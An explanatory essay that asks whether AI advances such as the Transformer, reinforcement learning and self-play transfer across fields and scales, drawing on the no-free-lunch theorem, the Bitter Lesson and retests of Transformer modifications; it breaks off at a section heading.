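# Are advances in AI general or local, and does generality mean that one winner takes all?

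## What makes an AI advance general or local?

An advance in artificial intelligence (AI) here means a new method, design, training procedure or trained model that improves what AI systems can do or lowers their cost. An advance is general if it helps across many fields, tasks or scales, and local if it helps only in the setting where it was found and in similar ones. The difference matters outside computer science because some people expect a general enough advance to put one laboratory or country ahead of everybody else.

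The Transformer is the usual example of a general advance. Researchers at Google published this neural network design in 2017 for translating between languages. Work on images, speech and tables of data had used separate designs, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these fields converging on the Transformer.

Small changes to the Transformer have a much poorer record. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) tested 19 of them, nearly all of which had been published as improvements, by training each version under identical conditions. Six scored higher than the unmodified design, six scored lower, and seven differed from it by no more than chance would explain. Only two of the gains remained statistically significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of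 comparisons.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. It then changes all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the process. The Transformer's distinctive part is attention, an operation that calculates, for each position in a text, how much weight to give to the other positions.

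Large language models usually go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of it. Zhao and colleagues used 23 billion pieces even for their smaller models. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often worked answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes whatever led to them more probable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 RL steps on two language models, drawing 16 attempts at each of 512 problems at every step.

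A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. Scores vary somewhat by chance, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. In the Transformer comparison, the unaltered design averaged 48.3 percent across twelve benchmarks, and repeat runs typically varied by about 0.2 points. The best alteration gained 0.9 points. When gains are this small, someone who trained each version only once and tested it on one benchmark could easily mistake luck for progress.

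### Four questions in one

Transfer means that an advance or skill from one setting gives a benefit in another. "Is it general?" can refer to four kinds of transfer:

- Does the method work in other research fields? What travels here is an idea, and people usually train a new model with it in the new field.
- Does a measured improvement survive a change of code, data or scale? The field can stay the same throughout. A change that helps a model with 200 million parameters may do nothing for one with 3 billion.
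- Does a skill trained in one subject help the same model in others? Practice in mathematics might improve a model's answers about law, or damage them.
- Does the technology find use across the economy?

A method can spread widely even if the models built with it perform poorly on new data. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) ranks the situations a trained model may face by how different they are from its training: fresh examples of the same kind, a different population, a different domain (cartoons instead of photographs), a new task, a new type of data, and finally reasoning with abstract concepts. Even in the first of these situations, popular image classifiers were at least 20 percentage points less accurate on newly collected photographs than on their training pictures. Researchers still used networks of this sort for many other visual tasks by keeping the trained parameters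 fixed and adding new layers on top.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is general in some senses and local in others. The method works in several fields, and has also produced strong programs for playing board games and writing code. It also worked on different starting models. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B, from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and both models' mathematics scores rose, though two models is a small sample. The skill carried over to other tasks far less dependably. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate at the first attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, while Gemma's fell. Both trained models are research models with no role in the economy, although the technology they belong to has a large one.

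### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the broadest kind of advance a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992; journal version 1995) defined it by three features: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, which keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes further inventions easier. Factories redesigned around electric motors, for instance, count as part of what electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau later used the three features to compare electricity with information technology.

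Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, seems to qualify. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite a comparison of 21 technologies by Avi Goldfarb and colleagues, based on how widely employers in different industries asked for each one in job advertisements. Machine learning showed the marks only after the rise of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) in the early 2010s. Besiroglu and colleagues also note a doubt from 2020 about the second mark, that progress might be unsustainable because it depended so heavily on growing amounts of compute. Models have kept improving since. Job advertisements are only a rough guide to use, though, and they describe machine learning as a whole, which can have all three marks even if most of the individual improvements within it are local.

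Wide use does not by itself give the inventor an advantage. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if the owner can stop other people from using it. A design is nonrival because, once it exists, any number of firms can use it for any number of purposes. A person's ability to add is rival because the person can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. Whether a design is excludable depends on the law and on technical protections such as encryption.

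Some AI advances are easier to keep from competitors than others. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) described the Transformer publicly, so anyone who read it could build one. The idea was nonrival, meaning that one company's use of it didn't limit another's, and in practice it was hard to keep competitors from using it. The parameters of a trained model are also nonrival, because they are a computer file that can be copied, but a company can keep the file on its own servers and sell only the model's answers. The chips that run the model are rival, since two companies can't use the same computing capacity at once. So a training method that works in every field might give its discoverer no lead, while a narrow model for designing one class of drugs could support a monopoly for years.

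A nonrival design also gives larger firms an advantage when its owner can exclude others from using it. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double production, the firm needs a second factory and a second workforce, but no second design. If it also doubles the engineering hours and this results in a 30-megabyte drive, doubling all the inputs triples the total storage it produces. This is part of the argument that a general advance could produce a single winner.

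### The no-free-lunch theorem

One theoretical result seems to rule out general methods. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The search methods they studied try candidate solutions one at a time and use the results so far to choose the next.

A tiny case shows why. Suppose there are three candidate solutions, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. A method may examine two candidates, and it succeeds if either is good. The first candidate is good in four of the eight problems. In the other four the method has learned only that its first choice was bad, and whichever candidate it examines next will be good in two of them. That makes six successes out of eight for every method, however clever. In the general statement, *f* is a problem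 (an assignment of scores to candidates), *m* is the number of different candidates examined, and *d* is the list of scores that the method finds. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. A method that always moves towards better solutions therefore does no better, on average, than one that always moves towards worse ones, or one that picks at random. The balance holds for totals and not necessarily for the number of wins: one method may beat another heavily on a few problems and lose to it slightly on many. Learning from examples obeys a similar theorem. Over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learning method averages 50 percent on cases it has not seen.

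Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem against the idea of general AI. They argue that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each one, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that attempts everything. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the paper's four authors, had already clashed publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over this point. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

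The theorem's average over "all possible problems" gives equal weight to every conceivable assignment of scores or labels, and nearly all of those are patternless. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten or more bits. Real datasets compress a great deal, so they come from a tiny fraction of the problems that the theorem averages over.

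They also tested whether problems in different fields have structure in common. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images, and fed them to networks designed for recognising pictures. The networks still learned patterns that held for unseen cases, and the team proved limits on their error. This is good evidence that very different problems share some structure, but weaker evidence for a single best method, since a network that beats chance on airline delays may still do worse than a tool made for tables.

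Wolpert and Macready themselves said that nobody faces a uniform mix of problems. In their geometric version of the theorem, a method performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. They also warned that knowing some structure exists does not justify any particular method, because the method has to fit that structure, a point that enthusiasts for general methods tend to leave out. The theorem therefore allows for very general advances if real problems have enough in common, but it does not establish how much they have in common.

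### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) holds that general methods that make use of computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because compute keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the supply of compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge of the subject the obvious way to improve a system. That helps for a while, but the gains level off, and methods that can use more compute overtake it as the price falls. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that appear to scale without limit.

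He gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Later measurements are consistent with these examples, at least in vision. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute accounts for 71 percent of the variation in performance on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

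In Sutton's argument, "general" describes a method rather than the system that uses it. The chess machine of 1997 used search, which is a general method, but the system was very local because it ran on special hardware and could only play chess. Sutton's cases are therefore evidence about whether methods spread between fields, but they are little evidence about whether a trained skill does.

Four successes chosen in hindsight are also a small sample, and even they contain some built-in knowledge. For example, the vision networks that Sutton praises use convolution, which builds in a human assumption about images by applying the same small pattern detector at every point.

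Researchers keep returning to such assumptions. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data to see whether language models that read everything as text can replace designs made for a particular kind of data. He found no general replacement. Protein models that read only the sequence of building blocks later gained a second input describing the molecule's shape. Chemistry models that read molecules as strings of letters lost track of rings and branches, so researchers attached tools that represent the molecule as a network of atoms. Rezaee screened the papers alone, however, and language models reading text are only one kind of general method. Sutton could also accept all of these cases, because he says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. He puts the turning point only "slightly" beyond the length of a typical research project, yet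 Go took two decades longer than chess. Without a clearer time limit, it is hard to say what result today would count against his view.

His rule also helps little in choosing between methods that all satisfy it. None of the 19 alterations to the Transformer builds in human knowledge of language, and all are part of a learning method that can use more compute, yet most brought no reliable gain. Of the two that passed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters, one broke down in all three training runs at 3 billion.

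## Which methods have spread across research fields?

Within about five years of the Transformer's publication, researchers were using it on photographs, proteins, the weather and robots as well as on translation. Researchers in each field kept attention but changed some of the rest: how the data become tokens (the pieces a network processes), what the design assumes about the subject, what the network has to predict during training, and where the training data come from. The changes ranged from very few for photographs to a great many for proteins.

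### From sentences to photographs, weather and robots

In the translation system a token was a word or a piece of a word. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used about 37,000 such pieces for English and German together. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and calculates three further lists from it: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these lists for all tokens gives the tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and attention is

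Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of a key. To update one token, the network multiplies its query with every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one matching score per token. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The result is an average of all the values, using those weights.

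The attention formula contains nothing specific to language, so it works on anything that can be cut into tokens. It also ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers marking each token's position. Their larger model, trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale.

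Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer to photographs in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, deliberately changing it as little as possible. They cut each picture into small squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and treated the squares as words. They trained the model to predict the picture's label ("tabby cat") instead of a translation. When trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The Transformer had to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, while convolutional networks have both assumptions built in.

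The ranking reversed with more data. After training on 303 million labelled pictures, the largest Transformer reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 percent for a convolutional network trained on the same collection, and it needed about a quarter of the computing time. Google owned that collection; a smaller Transformer trained on 14 million public pictures reached 85.30 percent. The design thus moved to a new field almost unchanged, but it needed far more data than the existing method.

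Chips and software also helped. Several groups had already designed special forms of attention for images, which were efficient in theory but ran poorly on the available chips. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stayed close to the original transformer, so they could reuse code that engineers had already made fast for language.

Weather forecasting required more adaptation because the Earth is round. The training task is simply to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) trained on 39 years of global records and reported the first AI forecasts to beat conventional physics-based ones in both accuracy and speed. Its tokens are blocks of atmosphere. An ordinary image Transformer treats a step to the right the same way everywhere in the picture, but on a latitude-longitude map a step east covers far less ground near the poles than at the equator.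 As *KunPeng* (2025) explains, *Pangu-Weather* replaced the image Transformer's position terms with ones specific to the Earth.

Other weather models changed the grid. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, a model that converts the map into a mesh of points on a sphere and then applies a Transformer to the points. *AICON* (2026) describes a model in operational use that runs attention on the triangular mesh of ICON, an existing physics-based system.

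Deep learning has spread to weather forecasting, but the case that it needed the Transformer in particular is weak. According to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026), Aurora and ArchesWeather are Transformers, but GraphCast, another prominent forecaster, is a graph neural network, in which neighbouring points exchange information. *U-Cast* (2026) reports state-of-the-art forecasts from a mostly convolutional network borrowed from image generation, with attention only in its innermost layers.

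Google's RT-2 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) is a robot-control model built from one already trained on web text and pictures. Google divided each component of a movement, such as how far the hand should go to the left, into 256 steps and gave each step a token, so that the model could output movements the same way it output words. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor RT-1, which had no such web training. Text and photographs were already abundant on the internet, but robot demonstrations were scarce, and Google had spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 of them with 13 robots. Some later robot models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), generate smooth motion directly instead of using tokens for movements.

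### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for more than 50 years biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years they hold a blind contest, CASP, to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

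Attention runs through the whole system, and some of its training methods also came from elsewhere. Hiding parts of the input and having the network fill them in is a technique from language models, for instance. But a standard Transformer reading the chain as a sentence would have been a very different program. The team rebuilt at least five things:

- The input includes related proteins from other species, lined up position by position. If two positions tend to mutate together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape.
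- Beside the sequences, the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates the entries in triangles, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.
- The final stage gives each amino acid a position and an orientation in space. A special form of attention compares points in three dimensions, in such a way that turning the whole protein around makes no difference.
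- The error measure lines up the predicted and true structures on one amino acid after another, and each time checks how far all the atoms are from where they should be.
- Laboratories had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. The team therefore had a first version of the network predict about 350,000 more, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on the mixture.

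Accuracy depended heavily on the input. It fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, the average score in the contest fell by 6.1 points out of 100. They credit the built-in physics and geometry with letting the network learn efficiently from limited data. This is consistent with the work of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which suggests that built-in assumptions help most when examples are scarce.

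Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) later removed some of this machinery in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. They dropped the orientations and the special treatment of rotation, and used a fairly standard image-generation method to place the atoms. They had already noticed that simplifying this part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only slightly. The new model was more accurate on proteins and also handled DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which would have been awkward with the old amino-acid machinery. They also reduced the processing of related sequences, but kept the table of pairs and its 48 processing blocks largely unchanged.

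*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went much further. The model, built at Apple, uses only ordinary Transformer blocks, with no table of pairs, no triangles and no related sequences. It learns about rotation from randomly turned examples. On one benchmark, its average score for overall shape was 0.837, close to AlphaFold 2's 0.863, where 1 is perfect. On harder targets from the 2020 contest, it scored 0.720 against AlphaFold 2's 0.845. Increasing the model's size from 100 million to 3 billion parameters raised its contest score from 0.611 to 0.720.

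General methods seem to be catching up as they grow, which partly supports Sutton's bitter lesson. SimpleFold is good evidence that a general design can absorb specialised knowledge once somebody has produced it, but weak evidence that the specialised work was unnecessary. Only about 160,000 of its training examples were experimental structures. Nearly 9 million were predictions by earlier models, many of them by AlphaFold 2, whose specialised design SimpleFold was meant to replace. SimpleFold also relied on a separate model trained on protein sequences.

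Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues point out in *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026) that most leading protein models still use triangles five years on. Their replacement, TriHyena, also works in triangles but adapts a method first developed for long text. In small-scale training runs, it could replace triangle attention with no loss of accuracy. When it also replaced the other triangle operation, accuracy where two molecules meet fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.290 to 0.251 between proteins. The drop may have another cause, since the model was trained on short stretches of protein and tested on much longer ones.

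### Tables and time series

Spreadsheet-like tables were harder for deep learning than photographs. The usual methods for tables are tree-based ones such as XGBoost, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each a series of questions like "is the patient over 60?" *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared the two approaches on 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows. The tree-based methods performed better even after extensive tuning of the neural networks. The paper attributes this to three features of tables. Many columns are irrelevant, which hurt the networks more than the trees. Each column has its own meaning, but some networks make no distinction between the original columns and mixtures of them. The right answer can also jump at a threshold, while neural networks tend to fit smooth curves.

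By 2025, eight years after the Transformer appeared, it had become a leading method for making predictions from small tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a Transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers together with the rows to be predicted, and fills in the missing answers without further training. In 2.8 seconds it beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. That version was meant for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limits to 50,000 and 2,000. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated comparison, found such pretrained models ahead on small datasets, but methods based on decision trees were still strong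 competitors overall.

Forecasting numbers over time, such as electricity demand, followed a similar course. Researchers published a series of elaborate Transformers for this task, each reported to beat the last. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) then tested a single-layer model that takes a weighted sum of past values. It beat the Transformers on nine standard datasets, often by 20 to 50 percent. Randomly shuffling the past values in the exchange-rate data hardly affected the Transformers' errors, which suggests that these models barely used the order of events.

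Earlier Transformers seem to have forecast time series poorly mostly because of their tokens and training data. Each token was a single moment in time, which held almost no information. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used stretches of consecutive values as tokens instead, much as image models use square patches of a photograph, and cut the average squared error by 21 percent compared with earlier Transformers. Amazon's Chronos (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) was pretrained on a large collection of real and artificial series. On 27 datasets it had never seen, it did about as well as models trained on each one. By late 2025 pretrained forecasters held the top places on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, although a simple method can still be hard to beat on a single series with little history.

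In both fields, the attention mechanism changed little between the failures and the successes, so an early negative result in a new field is poor evidence that a method is local. Researchers may just not have found the right tokens or enough data yet, which took years in these two fields.

### Self-play from Go to chess and Atari

In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) learned Go this way from the rules alone. Given a position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays the game to the end, and training adjusts the network to better predict both the search's choices and the winner. This makes later searches stronger, because they use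 the improved network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used AlphaZero to test whether a method for learning Go through self-play would also work for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They had to describe each game's board and moves to the network, allow for draws, and remove a trick that had exploited the symmetry of the Go board. After 44 million games against itself, the chess version played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. The method transferred very well to other games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the chess network could not play Go.

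AlphaZero still needed the exact rules, because its search had to compute the position that follows each move. MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) learned to predict the consequences that mattered, such as the reward and the likely winner, and used those predictions in its search. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. But MuZero still had to learn by playing, and its main Atari results used about 20 billion frames per game. That is years of continuous play, which is easy to collect only because an emulator can run many copies of a game faster than real time.

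This requirement limits where the approach can be used. The program needs a vast number of attempts, so each one must be quick and harmless, and it must end in a score that is hard to cheat. Researchers have looked for tasks outside games with these properties. MuZero reduced the data needed for YouTube videos by about 4 percent, a task where software can compress a video repeatedly and measure the result. AlphaTensor (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game in which arithmetic can confirm whether an answer is right. DeepMind's AlphaProof did the same for mathematical proofs, using the proof-checking language Lean to verify them. The approach doesn't suit designing a school curriculum, because attempts are slow and there is no agreed score. Compression programs and provers also need a source of suitably difficult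 problems, whereas a game program can play against itself and always face an opponent of equal strength.

### Swapping designs between molecules, proteins and text

These histories compare methods that different teams developed at different times. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) reports a more direct test. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 repeatedly altered the code of a small Transformer, trained it for five minutes and kept the change if the score improved. Wijaya ran searches of about 100 rounds each on three kinds of data: drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, protein sequences, and English web text. The study included 3,106 experiments, counting comparison runs.

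The searches produced different designs, and those for the same kind of data resembled one another more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). But when Wijaya trained the best design from one kind of data on another, it performed about as well as the design found on that data, ranging from 0.71 percent better to 0.80 percent worse across the six possible swaps. All 41 individual changes that he classified also met his criterion for being universal, which was a loss of less than 1 percent. He attributes the differences between designs to the order in which the agent happened to try things, not to molecules and text needing different networks.

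The 1 percent limit is loose, though, because the searches gained so little. By the paper's scores, the average improvement over the starting design was about 1.7 percent for molecules, 0.25 percent for proteins and 2.6 percent for text. A design could therefore lose the entire gain on proteins and still be within the limit. The design found for proteins lost 0.80 percent when used on text, nearly a third of the gain from searching on text directly. For molecules, adjusting only settings such as the learning rate worked better than redesigning the network.

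The experiment was also small. The models had 8.6 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model, and Wijaya ran only three to five searches for each kind of data. When he retrained 20 designs for two hours each, their ranking correlated only moderately (0.54) with the ranking after five minutes. He notes that specialised designs may matter more at larger scales. Trained layers transferred less well than designs did. Reusing a text model's layers on molecules, with all of them frozen, made results up to 16 percent worse.

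### Counting papers

Bibliometric studies, which analyse large collections of publications, can track a method across all of science. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) sorted AI publications and patents into three traditions: robotics, systems of symbols and rules, and learning from data. They found a marked shift from about 2009 towards learning, especially in papers outside computer science. They suggested that deep learning might be the "invention of a method of inventing", meaning a tool that changes how research is done.

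*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) covers about 80 million publications in 20 fields. Papers engaging with AI became roughly 13 times as common between 1985 and 2022, and within each field they spread to a wider range of journals. But when the researchers compared the texts of papers, they found that AI papers still tended to differ in content from other papers in their field.

AI research has become more uniform. Klinger and co-authors (2020) analysed 1.8 million preprints, about 100,000 of them on AI. As OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* reports, the variety of AI topics grew from the late 2000s, then stalled and began to shrink in the mid-2010s as work concentrated on deep learning. Companies, which took part in a fifth of AI papers in 2020, covered a narrower range of topics than universities. These findings are about variety within AI, so they don't show how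 far deep learning had spread into other sciences.

Fields may converge on a method because it is the best available, or because it is already widely used. The OECD essay points to economies of scale. Once many people use a technique, others write software for it, manufacturers build suitable chips and students learn it, which makes the technique more attractive whether or not it was better to begin with. Graphics processors, developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks but not other approaches to AI. The image Transformer benefited from the same effect in a small way, since it reused existing code written for language. It also brought a measured gain in accuracy, however, so convenience can't be the only explanation.

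Adoption is also weaker evidence than benefit because these studies mostly detect AI from the words in titles and abstracts, so a paper that tried deep learning and gained nothing from it counts the same as AlphaFold 2. Citations give some measure of value but are hard to interpret. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bianchini and co-authors that papers using deep learning get more citations on average and are more often big hits, but combine earlier ideas in less novel ways. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent. Productive and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the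 difference in publications and citations doesn't measure what AI did for them.

Blind contests such as CASP are much better evidence of benefit because they test old and new methods on the same unpublished results, but few fields hold such contests.

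## Do improvements found in one setting hold in another?

Where no blind contest exists, researchers can compare old and new methods fairly by retraining them under identical conditions. Two teams did this with published improvements to the Transformer, and most of the gains disappeared. Results in image recognition are more mixed. Some recent designs found by AI systems have carried over to new settings, usually with a smaller gain.

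### The 2021 retest

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used language models contained few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They built more than 40 variants of a 223-million-parameter model in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. They pretrained each variant on web text and fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarisation and question answering. Separately, they trained each one to translate English into German.

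Most variants did no better than the original. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function (the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input), or they made the model bigger or slower. Several other helpful variants came from the same codebase that the team used for its tests. Some variants helped on one task but not on another. For example, transparent attention raised the translation score slightly, from 26.62 to 26.80, but cut the language-understanding score from 71.7 to 54.3.

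The team considered five explanations:

- Their codebase might be unusual. They thought this unlikely, because one of the Transformer's inventors had written its version of the design and other teams had set records with it.
- Their tasks might be unusual. But the tasks covered most of the common uses of Transformers for language.
- Each change might need its own settings. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best still had a prediction error of 2.265, against 2.182 for the original design.
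- They might have programmed the changes wrongly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 changes, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.
- The changes might really not carry over to other code and other tasks.

They settled on the last explanation. Their process of elimination has gaps, since they tuned only one variant and half of the inventors never replied. The changes their colleagues had devised did succeed, which fits the explanation, but those colleagues may simply have had better ideas. If the explanation is right, a competitor who copies a published improvement may gain nothing from it, because the benefit depended on details of the inventor's code.

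### The 2026 repetition

Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and with larger models, of 1.2 billion parameters. (Their paper counts 20 modifications, but one of these is the unmodified baseline.)

To measure the effect of luck, they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points. It averaged 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent on the twelve tests, which gives a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.208. They then expressed each change's gain in standard deviations. For Softpick, which sets every below-average attention weight to zero, the calculation is

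*z* = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 = 4.47.

Two standard deviations is a reasonable threshold for a single test, because luck alone produces a larger difference only about one time in twenty. But if someone tests 19 useless changes, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026 and requires a *z* of about 3. Six changes scored above 2, but only Softpick and HybridNorm scored above 3.

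Even these two results are less certain than they look, because the calculation treats 0.208 as exact although it is an estimate from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times. A test that accounts for uncertainty in the spread gave *p* = 0.0053, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Multiplied by 19, this is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. HybridNorm had only one run at this size.

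The team then retrained the baseline and twelve of the changes with 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. HybridNorm rescales some of the network's numbers after a processing step instead of before it, which is known to make deep networks unstable, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Training also broke down with two other changes, but both had already lowered scores in the smaller model.

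| Change | What it does | Score at 1.2 billion | *z* | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 49.2 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales numbers at different points | 49.0 | +3.2 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys before matching them | 48.8 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different activation function to QK-Norm | 48.6 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
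| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | 42.2 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Sets each attention weight separately | 32.2 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

The results for the larger models were better than the paper's title suggests. All seven of the promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking was very different. Softpick dropped from first to sixth, and QK-Norm + GeGLU, whose result had been within the noise at the smaller size, came first. A strict threshold guards against false discoveries, but it also discards small gains that are real. But the team trained the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven changes look better than they are.

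### Similar loss, much worse answers

Developers often compare designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. Loss takes little compute to calculate, but it can be badly misleading. For example, Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, yet its average test score was 16 points lower.

In ordinary attention the weights must add up to one, so one token gains weight only if others lose it. Sigmoid Attention drops this rule, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it then spreads attention too thinly to pick out a single earlier word. This defect hardly shows in an average over all words, because a model can guess most of them from grammar and the nearby text, but it matters a great deal when an answer depends on finding one particular word. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage,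 fell from 42 percent to almost zero. That fall accounts for only 3.5 points of the drop in the twelve-test average, so the model must have become worse at other tasks too.

For some changes, a higher loss did go with a worse score. AttnRes had a loss 13 percent above the baseline's and scored 42.2 percent. But SSMax, another change to attention, scored 42.1 percent with a loss only 3 percent above the baseline's. Narang and colleagues had already found that the link between loss and later performance varied by task, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for language understanding and 0.69 for answering factual questions.

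### Tuning each change

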